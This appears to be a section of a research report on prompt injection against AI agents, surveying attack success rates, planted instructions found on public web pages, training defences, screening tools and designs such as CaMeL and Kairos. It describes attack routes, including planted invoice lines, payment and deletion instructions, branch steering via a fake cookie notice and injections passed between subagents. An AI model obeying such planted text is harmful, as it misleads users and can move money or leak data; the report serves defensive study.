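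Much of the result for Claude Fable 5.1 describes an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, because Anthropic's software passes requests to that model when a classifier detects possible cybersecurity misuse. This happened to about 64% of requests in the stronger test. None of the 2,826 requests that Claude Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The classifier may have sent the more dangerous requests to Opus 4.8, so the two groups are not strictly comparable. Someone using the product would still face the combined attack success rate of 57%.

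Coding was the weak point in only some tests. In the competition, coding agents had the lowest overall attack success rate, at 2.5%, compared with 4.8% for agents calling tools. Most of the fixed attacks that succeeded against Claude Fable 5.1 were in tasks carried out through a screen. But when Shade attacked the model in 14 such scenarios, only two of its 2,800 attempts succeeded. A low rate in one setting is therefore weak evidence that the rate will be low in another, even for the same model.

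Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) reports that the model did about as well as Claude Opus 5, or better, on every injection test. It also warns that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

### From one attempt to many

A small rate per attempt can become a large risk when an attacker keeps trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

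1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

At the lowest success rate in the competition, *p* = 0.5%, an attacker who made 200 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Real attempts are not independent, as the Shade results show. With probes on, the earlier attacker succeeded in 0.39% of its attempts on Claude Opus 5. If that rate had applied equally to every attempt, 200 attempts would have produced at least one success in about 54% of scenarios, or roughly 22 of the 40. The attacker actually succeeded in 11, repeatedly in some of them, and failed all 200 attempts in each of the other 29.

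Success rates also vary between individual attacks. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same model they had first worked on, the attacks worked again at least half the time for the Claude and GPT families. An average of 0.5% can therefore combine many attacks that almost never work with a few that work about half the time. Someone who has found one of those few has much better odds than 0.5%, and can email it to a thousand companies. An adaptive attacker's success rate may also rise with practice. The 63% is a useful warning about persistence, but it can't be used to predict what will happen to a particular company.

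The Trajectory Labs result of zero successes in 720 attempts rules out a true success rate above about 0.4% with 95% confidence, assuming the attempts were independent. If the true rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no successes would be (1 − *p*)^720, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.4%. At a rate of 0.4%, an attacker with 200 independent attempts would still have a 55% chance of at least one success.

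Even this may be too optimistic, because the ten runs of each scenario were so similar. If all ten would always have ended the same way, the test contained only 72 independent observations, and the highest success rate consistent with zero successes rises to about 4%. The right figure probably lies between the two, and both apply only to attacks like those in the test.

A success rate of zero in one test may not hold in another. Anthropic later prepared attacks on browser tasks against Claude Opus 4.7 and ran them ten times in each of 110 scenarios. In auto mode, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 again had no failures, but one of the 1,100 attempts against Claude Fable 5 succeeded. Anthropic rated that attack as low in severity, and it also came through a request that the software had passed to Claude Opus 4.8.

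### Planted instructions on the open web

Laboratory rates do not show how often agents encounter attacks in ordinary use. In April 2026 Google reported on a search for planted instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive that adds a snapshot of two to three billion web pages each month. Its researchers searched for common phrases addressed to AI systems, had a Gemini model judge whether the text was out of place on its page, and checked the results by hand. They needed the last two steps because most of the initial matches were articles and research papers about prompt injection.

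Many of the planted instructions Google found were harmless. Some website owners asked AI systems to change their tone as a joke or to add context to a summary. Others wanted agents to recommend their business over competitors, or to stay away. One page sent agents to a second page that never finished loading. A small number of pages tried to steal data, and several told the agent to delete files on the user's machine. Google thought the deletion attempts were unlikely to work and found little sign of the more advanced methods that security researchers published in 2025.

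The number of malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave the percentage but not the counts, so the increase could be a few pages or many. Its search could also miss instructions with unusual wording, and the archive it searched leaves out most social media and any page behind a login.

The security company Forcepoint published its own findings in the same week, as reported in Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. One page contained complete instructions for a PayPal payment, written for agents that can spend money. Another had instructions meant to send agents to a donation link. A third example appeared on many sites and seemed to be a test of which AI systems would respond.

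Neither Google nor Forcepoint found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but Forcepoint saw the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tools rather than isolated experiments. Google expects attacks to become more frequent and more sophisticated as agents gain abilities worth exploiting and attackers automate their work.

Both companies counted planted instructions, not agents that obeyed them, so their findings do not give an attack success rate. They also searched public web pages, whereas the planted text in EchoLeak and ShadowLeak arrived by private email.

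## Training models to resist planted instructions and screening what they read

A developer can lower the attack success rate by training the model to ignore planted text or by screening tool results before the model acts on them. Neither method changes what the agent is allowed to do. The office agent could still pay any known supplier up to £500, but a sentence in the Harlow Print invoice should be less likely to make it do so.

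### Ranking the sources of instructions

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) argued that models were easy to hijack because they often gave a stranger's text the same priority as the developer's rules. It proposed ranking the developer's message first, the user's second and tool results last. Under this ranking, a model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is consistent with the higher-ranked ones, and otherwise ignore it.

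To teach this, they took existing examples of a model browsing the web and had a second model insert instructions into the search results. They then trained the first model to give the answer it would have given without the inserted instructions. For the office agent, a training example would contain the clerk's request and an invoice with an extra demand for £450, and the correct response would be a single payment of £480.

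The method improved GPT-3.5 Turbo's resistance by up to 63% on the main tests. It also helped against injections through tools other than the browser, even though the training had not covered them. The model became somewhat more likely to refuse harmless requests that looked like attacks, and Wallace and colleagues expected that powerful attacks would still work.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe OpenAI's newer version, which ranks system, developer, user and tool messages in that order. Let *B*₀ be all possible responses and *C*ᵢ the responses that the *i*-th role's instructions allow. Going down the ranking, the model keeps

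*B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *C*ᵢ if the two sets overlap, and *B*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ₋₁ if they do not.

A lower-ranked instruction can therefore narrow the choice of responses, but it has no effect if following it would break a higher-ranked one.

This rule only settles conflicts between instructions, and a planted instruction may not conflict with any other. The clerk asked the agent to pay an invoice but never told it not to pay an older balance, so the rule, read literally, permits both payments. The 2024 training closed this gap by teaching models to ignore every instruction in a web page or tool result. An agent that did so strictly would also ignore a line on the invoice asking customers to quote a particular payment reference.

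That line could match, word for word, the "correction" another customer emailed to divert the clerk's payment to their own bill. Harlow Print, unlike the other customer, is entitled to choose the reference for its invoice, but a ranking that puts all tool results on one level does not record that difference.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results on tasks it attempts. An attacking model wrote each conflicting message during training, and a short program graded the response. Some tasks counted a refusal as a failure, because a model could otherwise learn to refuse whenever it saw the word "password". Average resistance over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and resistance to human testers who adapted their attacks rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. The trained model did slightly worse in ordinary conversation, where its win rate against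 an older OpenAI model fell from 71% to 66%. Many of these tests involve users who try to override a developer's rules, so they are only indirect evidence about planted text.

Researchers are still looking for better training examples. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) produces both the right and the wrong answer to each conflict by running small programs.

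All of this training depends on the harness labelling each text correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) calls correct labelling a security requirement, because a trained model gives more weight to whatever has a privileged label. If the harness pasted the invoice into the user's turn, the model would treat the printer's words as having the clerk's authority. Even correct labels have limited effect on models that judge a text partly by how it sounds, as Ye and colleagues found.

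### Training on pairs of answers

A model can also learn from a good and a bad answer to the same input. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, started with ordinary pairs of a request and some data, and inserted an unrelated request into the data. Suppose the user asks for a recipe for the dish named in a document, and the document says "omelette" but also asks about the origins of yoga. The preferred answer is the recipe, and the rejected answer is about yoga. Training minimises

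loss = −log σ( *β* [ log(π(good) / π₀(good)) − log(π(bad) / π₀(bad)) ] ),

where π is the probability that the model now gives an answer, π₀ is the probability before training, σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and *β* is a fixed weight. The loss falls as the recipe gains probability relative to the answer about yoga. Measuring both against the original model discourages other changes.

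Hand-written attacks never succeeded against the trained models, and computer-optimised attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time in most tests. Chen and colleagues also reported that the models remained about as useful as before.

That last finding did not hold for larger models working as agents. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) applied the original method to a 70-billion-parameter model and tested it on AgentDojo. With no attack present, the share of tasks the model completed fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. The training had always put the planted request at the end of the data, so the model had learned to ignore the last instruction, which in an agent's context was often the user's request.

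The new version puts about half of the planted requests at the beginning and uses answers the model itself wrote before training, instead of answers from an older model. With both changes, the model completed 84.5% of the AgentDojo tasks, and attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time, compared with 14.7% before any training. Only this model completed more tasks than before, while three others given the same training completed slightly fewer.

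The 1.9% figure comes from fixed attacks that were not adapted to the model. On a simpler test, where an attacker with access to the model's weights optimised each attempt, 47.1% of attempts succeeded, compared with 98.1% against the model without training to resist planted instructions. Few real attackers have that access to a commercial model, but anyone can download the weights of an open one.

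### Training against an attacker that learns

A model trained on a fixed set of attacks may learn to resist those attacks and little else. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI now trains an attacking model and several defending models together. The software pauses a defender's task at one tool result or file and lets the attacker edit that result or file. The attacker can try several versions before choosing one, and the defender then continues the task. The attacker is rewarded if the defender takes the harmful action. The defender is rewarded for resisting and for finishing the user's task; if it were rewarded only for resisting, it could succeed by doing nothing.

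OpenAI used earlier versions of this attacker to train every production model since GPT-5.2, and GPT-Red itself to train GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues call GPT-5.6 OpenAI's most robust model so far but write that robustness "remains far from solved".

### Text that goes missing

Training a model to disregard planted text can make it drop text that the user needs. Most injection tests miss this problem because they check only whether the model resisted the attack. A model asked to translate a document passes whether it translates a planted sentence or leaves it out.

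*Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,168 examples that show the difference. In one, the user asks for a list of the universities in a document, and the document contains a planted question about which state Stanford University is in. A model that obeys the planted text answers "California". One that treats it as data adds Stanford to the list, and one that ignores it leaves Stanford out.

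Two models with SecAlign training obeyed 0.7% of the planted questions but dropped 26% and 29% of them. Llama 3.3 70B without that training obeyed 52% and dropped 3.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 obeyed about 15% and dropped 32%, while GPT-5.4 obeyed 26% and dropped 17%. None of the 48 configurations did well on both measures. More reasoning made models less likely to obey but did not help them keep more of the text. Because the planted questions were harmless, the rates do not show how often these models would make an unauthorised payment.

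Whether a model should keep or drop text that looks like an instruction depends on the job. A translator should keep every sentence of a customer review, including one that tells readers to ignore the other reviews. An agent that can spend money may do better to drop such a sentence. *SecFid* (2026), the project's web page, reports that further training can make a model drop such text less often. The researchers trained one SecAlign model to prefer processing planted text to ignoring it, and ignoring it to obeying it. On an editing task, the model did not drop the text in 83.2% of examples, up from 46.5% before the training, and it still resisted 99% of the planted questions.

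### Marking, scoring and parsing tool results

A developer who cannot retrain a model can change what it reads. The easiest method is spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so the model can recognise it. In its simplest form, the harness puts special symbols around each tool result and tells the model to ignore any commands between them. This leaves the text unchanged, so it should do little harm to the model's performance, but it works only if the model ignores the marked commands as told.

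A detector is a separate model that scores each tool result for signs of an injection. If the score is above a threshold, the harness withholds the result or stops the task. The score depends only on the text, so the detector will tend to miss a planted instruction that reads like ordinary office mail, as the one in EchoLeak did, and to reject genuine mail that contains commands.

*Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) describes a method that gives the agent only the information it needs from a tool result. When the agent decides to call a tool, the harness prompts the model to specify the data it expects, the format and any limits on the values. Another call to the model then extracts only that data from the result. The office agent might specify an amount below £500, a date and an account number, and would then not receive the sentence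 about an older balance.

Some tasks, such as summarising an email, require the whole text. For these, Yu and colleagues first show the text to a model and check whether it responds with a tool call. If it does, they treat the text as suspect and have the model remove the words that triggered the call.

They compared these methods on AgentDojo. The table gives their results for Qwen3-32B, an open model, against the strongest of three fixed attacks.

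| Defence | Tasks completed with no attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.5% | 29.8% |
| Spotlighting with delimiters | 80.4% | 25.1% |
| Detector | 37.1% | 6.3% |
| Parsing, then trigger check | 45.4% | 0.1% |
| Trigger check, then parsing | 37.1% | 0.0% |

The combined parser almost eliminated these attacks, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. Much of that drop came from the trigger check, which sometimes removed text that the task required. With parsing alone and the whole conversation available to the parser, the model completed 72.2% of tasks. Its average attack success rate was 0.69%, compared with 10.33% for the undefended model (both averages include runs with no attack). Parsing alone is probably the better choice for an agent that mostly needs amounts and dates.

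Parsing cannot detect a false value that has the right format. Yu and colleagues give the example of a payment to a doctor whose contact entry contains a thief's address. The parser passes the address on because it is correctly formatted. The other customer's payment reference would get through for the same reason.

### Repeating a step without the suspect text

Some harmful actions are easier to recognise by their cause. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2026) tests whether a proposed action depends on suspect text by removing it and asking the model again. The harness saves the agent's state after each tool result and repeats the next step several times without running any tool calls.

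In one repeat, a fixed question replaces the user's request and asks whether the tool result is trying to direct the agent, and in which passages. The harness deletes those passages, restores the user's request and checks whether the model still proposes the same action. Zhang and colleagues measure the dependence as

*P*(action | request, full result) − *P*(action | request, cleaned result).

If the office agent proposes a second payment of £450 only when the sentence about an older balance is present, the difference is 1. If it proposes the £480 payment with or without that sentence, the difference is 0. The harness raises an alarm when the difference is positive and the repeats with the fixed question also link the deleted passages to an action. It can also detect a gradual change over three steps. After an alarm, the agent continues from the cleaned text.

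The £480 payment also depends on the invoice, which contains the amount and account number, so the method has to delete instructions but keep facts. None of 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo or Qwen3-Max, whereas 26% to 39% succeeded on average without a defence. The agents finished the user's task in 76.1% of attacked runs. The harness intervened wrongly in 2% to 5% of harmless tasks, compared with 61% to 65% for a detector.

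Continuing from the cleaned text accounts for much of this advantage. In one set of office tasks, agents under attack completed 92% with the full method and 55% when the harness stopped at an alarm. The repeats increased the average time for harmless tasks from 17 seconds to 38, and these tasks used two and a half times as many tokens.

Protection was weaker on longer tasks, where 11 of 96 attacks succeeded. Zhang and colleagues also designed 36 attacks against their own method. Of these, 19 worked on the undefended agent and two still worked with the defence on. Those two attacks supplied a false fact instead of an instruction.

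### A warning instead of a block

Anthropic uses a milder form of screening in Claude Code's auto mode. A probe scans file contents, web pages and other tool results before the agent reads them. If something looks like an injection, the agent still receives it, but with a warning from the probe to treat it as suspect and return to what the user asked for.

A false alarm therefore does less harm than it would with a detector that withholds text. If the probe flagged the genuine Harlow Print invoice, the agent could still read it and pay. But the agent may also read the warning and obey planted text anyway. Anthropic's post gives no separate figures for how often the probe misses an injection or how often its warnings change the outcome.

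The automated reviewer is a separate check because it receives the user's messages and the proposed tool calls but not the tool results. A planted sentence would have to get past the probe or make the agent follow it despite the warning, and then lead to an action that the reviewer classifies as safe and in line with the user's request. Anthropic argues that getting past both stages is much harder than getting past either alone.

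### Attackers who adapt

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that many published defences failed against attackers who adapted to them. The parser's 0.1% result covers only three known attacks, so it is little evidence of how the parser would handle an attacker who had studied it. Zhang and colleagues did test adapted attacks, but 19 working attempts by the defence's own designers are a small sample.

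Defenders reply that a method can be useful without being reliable on its own. Meta-SecAlign still stopped about half of the optimised attacks, and it requires no extra computation when the model runs. Chen and colleagues recommend combining training with detectors, filters and limits on actions. If training stopped 90% of attempts and a detector independently caught 90% of the rest, 1% would succeed. The true rate is likely to be higher, because an attacker who can test attacks against both will look for text that gets past both.

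Each defence also makes an attack harder, but where the harm from one successful attack would be irreversible, the company needs limits that still apply even if the model follows the instructions planted in the invoice.

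## Designing agents so that untrusted text cannot choose the action

Other defences are designed to limit what can happen when a model obeys planted text, on the assumption that it sometimes will. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) supports this approach, arguing that engineers should harden the whole system and treat the model as one unreliable part of it.

### Taking away one ability

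The simplest designs remove one of the agent's abilities. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. EchoLeak needed all three: Copilot's access to company files, an outsider's email, and an image request that carried the data out.

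Suppliers usually fix such flaws by blocking the way data could leave. Willison points out that they cannot do this for users who connect tools from several suppliers, and advises those users to avoid combining the three abilities. Even a single tool can provide all three. One connector for the code-hosting site GitHub could read public reports that anyone can file, read private code, and publish changes.

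Theft of data is only one kind of harm. If the invoice persuades the office agent to pay an extra £450, the company loses money even though no secret has leaked. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) therefore uses broader conditions. Within one session, an unsupervised agent may have at most two of these properties:

- **A:** process untrustworthy inputs
- **B:** have access to sensitive systems or private data
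- **C:** change state or communicate externally

Property B covers sensitive systems as well as the private data that Willison describes. Property C also includes changes of state, so a payment or a deletion counts even if nothing leaks. An agent that needs all three properties must be supervised, through human approval or another reliable means of validation.

The office agent has all three, since it reads mail from anyone, has access to the bank account and makes payments. The company could restrict one of them. Meta's example email assistant keeps A and B but can send new messages only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft. The company's supplier list restricts payments in a similar way, but it would not stop the extra £450 because Harlow Print is on the list. Meta presents the rule as protection against the worst consequences of prompt injection, and says it does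 not cover an agent's own mistakes or replace least privilege, the principle that a program gets only the access its current task needs.

Meta also lets an agent change its properties during a session. It might browse the web without access to anything private, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) shows that the timing of such a change matters, using computer-checked proofs about agents that follow a plan fixed before they read anything untrusted. Dongol compares each agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and limits but never obeys planted text. The real agent is secure if an attacker can learn no more from it than from the reference agent.

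An agent meets this standard if, when it first reads something untrusted, it permanently loses every tool that planted text could call. The proof assumes that each planted instruction causes a single call and that the attacker cannot see the timing of messages. If the agent reads an untrusted email and loses its sending tool only afterwards, before opening a secret file, the file is safe, but anything sensitive already in the agent's memory may have been sent. Meta's switch has the same weakness unless the agent starts with no sensitive data. Dongol also notes that an agent would meet the standard even if all its calls were blocked, so its usefulness needs a separate check.

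### Planning before reading

The office agent can't give up its payment tool after reading the invoice, because paying the invoice is its job. In 2023 Willison proposed dividing such work between two models. A planning model receives the user's request and can call tools, while a reading model with no tools processes the untrusted text. The planning model never receives that text or the reading model's results, which it refers to only by name.

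*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) identifies a gap in this design. Willison (2025) retells the paper's example in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks an agent to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. Text planted in the notes cannot add a step to the plan, but it can make the reading model return the attacker's address, and the agent then sends the document there.

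Their own system, CaMeL, addresses this by having the planner write the plan as a program in a restricted version of Python, which a special interpreter runs. The interpreter attaches tags, called capabilities, to each value to record where it came from and who may read it. Any value computed from untrusted text also counts as untrusted. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a policy, which is ordinary code that checks the tags and allows or blocks the call.

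### The invoice as a program

For the clerk's request to pay the Harlow Print invoice, a planner might write this simplified program before anyone has opened the email:

```
1  email   = search_mail("Harlow Print invoice")
2  invoice = read_file(email.attachment)
3  amount  = ask_reader("amount due", invoice, type=Money)
4  account = ask_reader("account number", invoice, type=Account)
5  pay(payee="Harlow Print", account=account, amount=amount)
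```

| Line | What happens | What the interpreter records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The interpreter runs the search and stores the email. The planner does not see it. | The email is untrusted, because an outsider wrote it. |
| 2 | The interpreter opens the attachment and stores its text. | The invoice is untrusted, because it came with the email. |
| 3 | The reading model reads the invoice and must return a sum of money. It returns £480. | The amount is untrusted, because it came from the invoice. |
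| 4 | The reading model must return an account number. | The account number is untrusted for the same reason. |
| 5 | The interpreter applies the payment policy, then calls the payment tool. | The payee's name is trusted, because it came from the clerk's request. |

Suppose the policy allows a payment below £500 if the account number matches the supplier list's entry for the payee, and otherwise requires the clerk's approval. The genuine invoice passes. If a thief has changed the account number on the invoice, it won't match, and the payment won't go through unless the clerk approves it.

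If the invoice contains the sentence about an older balance of £450, the reading model may treat it as true. But the second transfer cannot happen, because the reading model has no payment tool and the program contains only one payment. The reading model could still return £499 as the amount due, and this policy would allow that payment. To prevent it, the company would need another rule, perhaps one that compares the amount with the original order.

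The program limits which calls can occur, whatever the invoice says, but the safety of the values in those calls depends on the policies. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that someone has to write and maintain these policies, and that users who receive too many questions may start approving everything. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes a tool that does some of the checking before the program runs, for instance to make sure that the new password in any password change comes from a trusted source. It could check 22 of the 28 policies written for AgentDojo, while the other six depended on information available only while the program runs.

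The separation can also improve privacy. The company that supplies the planner sees the clerk's request but not the invoice, and the reading model can be a small one that runs on the clerk's own computer.

### Results on AgentDojo

On AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded against CaMeL with GPT-4o, and it completed 53.6% of tasks when there was no attack. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) cites these published figures alongside its own test of GPT-4o without a defence, in which the model completed 83.0% of tasks and attacks succeeded 57.7% of the time. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an ordinary agent.

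Another test found a larger loss of usefulness. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the competing defence. The testers had adapted CaMeL's published code to fit their setup, which may account for part of the difference.

An attack success rate of 0% on AgentDojo doesn't show that CaMeL is safer than much simpler defences. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also recorded 0% with a model that removes suspicious instructions from each tool result, and their agent completed 74.1% of ordinary tasks. They concluded that the benchmark's attacks were too weak. The reason to prefer CaMeL is that no wording in the invoice can add a payment to a finished program, whereas a model that filters text may miss a new attack.

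CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less for more capable models. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models on industrial tasks that a lead agent divided among several others. Protecting every agent with CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

### When one agent instructs another

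Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that CaMeL's guarantee can fail when an agent hands part of its task to a second agent, called a subagent. Suppose the office agent passes payments to a separate payments agent, and both use CaMeL. The office agent's program might include text from the invoice in its message to the payments agent. The payments agent treats that message as its user's request, so its planner reads the printer's words as if the clerk had written them.

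One demonstration used three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. Text planted in the applicant database passed through two of the agents without changing their programs, but the third received it as part of its instructions and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

The remedy divides each message into two parts. One part is the instruction, and the interpreter prevents it from containing anything that came from a tool. The other part carries values from tools, with their tags, and the subagent's planner never receives it. On a version of AgentDojo with several agents, the average attack success rate was 12.9% with no defence, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL separately, and zero with the divided messages. Every attack that succeeded against the separate CaMeL agents had reached another agent's instructions.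 On the industrial tasks, dividing the messages lowered the completion rate by a further 3.2 percentage points on average.

A similar problem arises when an agent saves something for a later request, since untrusted text remains untrusted after it is saved. *SPA* (2026) describes an agent that keeps the tags on saved results and hides their contents from the planner when a new request uses them.

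### Agents that operate a screen

CaMeL's policies depend on tools with a clear purpose, such as sending an email. An agent that operates a computer through its screen mostly clicks and types, and the effect of a click depends on what is under the pointer. Its planner also has to prepare for cookie notices, login pages and failed clicks without seeing them.

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the planner write the whole program at the start, with a branch for each situation it predicted. At each point, a reading model described the screen, and another call compared the description with the planner's predictions. The program then chose a branch and clicked or typed. The programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five and four for AgentDojo programs.

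They tested the design on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks. Of the 109 automatically graded tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without the defence, the protected agent completed 57% in at least one of five attempts, but only 28% on the first. The 57% is achievable in practice only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded. The protected agent used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected one.

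Foerster and colleagues left out CaMeL's data policies because it is hard to judge a click from its coordinates. They then showed how an attacker could exploit this gap with a method they call branch steering. The attacker changes what the reading model reports, without adding any action, so that the program takes a branch the planner wrote for another situation. In one test, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The program already contained a step for dismissing such notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement, which opened the attacker's website.

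Checking the page's underlying code stopped only some of these advertisements. A second model that checked the reading model's answers had trouble telling false notices from real ones, and making it stricter interfered with ordinary tasks. The attacker needed only a single click, and the agent never left its program in any of these attacks.

### Checking a value against another source

Separating planning from reading does not show whether a value is true, and both branch steering and the false account number exploit this limit. Parameter poisoning therefore remains possible wherever a policy does not check the value. Dongol's proofs have a similar limit. Withdrawing tools stops planted calls, but planted code that can change the plan's stored values may still leak a secret through a message the plan was going to send anyway. The proofs also do not cover attacks that leak nothing, such as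 a payment to the wrong account.

One partial remedy is to restrict what the model that reads untrusted text can return. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) proposes letting the planner see information from that text only if it belongs to a small set of approved data types. A number can't contain a sentence telling the agent to make another payment. But a false account number can still get through, and a wrong yes or no can make the program take the wrong branch.

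*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) adds a check on the value itself. Before the agent can treat a value from an untrusted source as trusted, a component that has not seen the value works out the expected answer from trusted sources. Ordinary code then compares the two. For the invoice, the component would look up Harlow Print's account number on the supplier list, and the code would compare it with the number on the invoice. A thief who supplies a false number can make the check fail, but cannot use the invoice's wording to make it pass.

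The trusted sources can include the user's instructions, a contact book, approved websites and the planner's existing knowledge. Seip and colleagues also show the planner part of the screen. Their software hides everything at first, then reveals the areas it classifies as unchangeable by outsiders. On 160 human-labelled screens, its rules revealed no untrusted free text but hid more than half of the trusted content.

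They tested the system on 78 tasks in which an attacker replaced a value the agent needed, for instance with an email address that closely resembled a colleague's. The table below shows the results with Qwen3.8-27B as the planner. The last column covers 36 ordinary OSWorld tasks with no attack.

| Agent | Replaced value: tasks where an attack succeeded in any of three runs | Replaced value: tasks completed | No attack: tasks completed |
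|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 43.6% | 53.4% | 58.3% |
| CaMeL for screens | 0% | 18.8% | 8.3% |
| Seip and colleagues' system | 0% | 50.9% | 30.6% |

The new system lost little usefulness on the attacked tasks, but it completed about half as many ordinary tasks as the unprotected agent. With GPT-5.6-Luna, it used 7.5 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent, or 4.2 times as many when the software could reuse earlier processing. It does not prevent the agent from revealing private information, for example in a public post. Some facts also have no independent source. If the user asks for a second-hand laptop in good condition, the seller's description may be the only evidence of its condition.

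A strong model may resist many of these attacks without such a design. Seip and colleagues ran ten of the harder ones against Claude models with Anthropic's normal safeguards. Claude Opus 5 resisted all ten and completed all ten ordinary tasks, while Claude Sonnet 5 twice sent a sales report to someone impersonating a colleague. Ten fixed attacks are too few to settle whether the extra protection is worth the lost tasks for a company that uses Claude Opus 5, especially as that model did badly against Anthropic's stronger automated attacker.

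### When the document has to decide the next step

Suppose the clerk writes, "do whatever Harlow Print's email asks". The steps are in the email, so a planner that isn't allowed to read it cannot write the program. Foerster and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of separating planning from reading. The system that Seip and colleagues built checks for such requests before it starts and prompts the user to be more specific.

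Other requests need the document for only part of the decision. If the clerk wants the invoice paid unless the printer has withdrawn it, the planner can write both branches and let the email determine which one runs. This works when the planner can foresee the possibilities, but it is harder when each discovery changes what to do next, as when an agent looks for the cause of a software fault. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) criticises a fixed division between two models as too rigid. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) found in *Kairos* that agents using defences that fix the plan in advance completed almost no work on open-ended tasks.

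Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose designs that deliberately prevent an agent from solving arbitrary tasks, and they consider the added security worth the lost flexibility (discussed in Willison, 2025, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*). That trade-off is probably worthwhile for an agent that pays similar invoices every month, but it is less attractive for a general assistant, whose users want help with tasks that nobody planned for.

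Foerster and colleagues reply that many tasks depend on the screen less than they appear to, and that better planners will write better programs. Their tests support the second point, because the choice of planner affected the results more than the choice of model that read the screen. A planner can also work one step at a time, with untrusted values hidden from it, as in the related system FIDES. When Foerster and colleagues tested a FIDES version, it completed a similar share of tasks but used about 30 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent, because it sent the planner the whole history at every step.

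*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) argues that a fair comparison should also count how often an agent needs a person's help. If the interpreter can establish that an account number came from the supplier list, the clerk doesn't need to confirm it. The paper's planner, PRUDENTIA, has access to the policies while it plans, so it can choose steps that comply. It completed more tasks and needed less human help than earlier systems that enforced the same policies without giving the planner access to them.

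Kairos, a system by Hempel and colleagues, runs an ordinary agent on an isolated virtual machine without fixing its plan in advance, and checks every file change and network request that would leave the machine. A policy settles most cases immediately. Kairos holds the uncertain ones while the agent continues, so that later actions can show what the earlier ones were for. A language model or a person then decides before anything becomes irreversible. On AgentDojo, Kairos reduced the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%, and the agent completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks, about as many as without the defence.

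Kairos makes a narrower guarantee than CaMeL. Even if an attacker fully controls the agent, nothing leaves the machine until Kairos releases it, but Kairos does not guarantee that each release is right. The language model that decides uncertain cases reads untrusted text, so an attacker can try to manipulate it too. When Hempel and colleagues removed that model and refused every uncertain case, the attack success rate stayed about the same, but the agent completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks.

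## How agents fill the gaps in vague instructions

The office agent can delete the wrong files without anyone attacking it. When the clerk types "clear out the old drafts", the request names no files, but the delete tool needs file names, so the agent has to choose them. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) calls a request underspecified when its words and the available context do not determine a single sequence of actions. The same words could be clear in an office with a written rule that drafts expire after a year.

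### From a phrase to a delete command

In the worked example, the agent listed the Drafts folder, took "old" to mean unopened for a year, and put the nine matching file names into the delete call.

The agent could instead have taken "old" to mean that a newer version exists, in which case last week's brochure could be old and a two-year-old contract template could still be current. The finished command lists nine files and doesn't show how the agent interpreted "old". The harness can check whether the agent is allowed to delete those files, but it can't check whether they are the ones the clerk meant.

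A request can leave open which action the user wants, which objects it should affect, or how far the effects may extend. "Deal with the old drafts" leaves the action open, since the user may want the drafts archived rather than deleted. "Clear out the old drafts" makes the action fairly clear but doesn't specify which files count as old drafts. Even a request that listed every file would leave unclear whether the files should also disappear for colleagues who share the folder.

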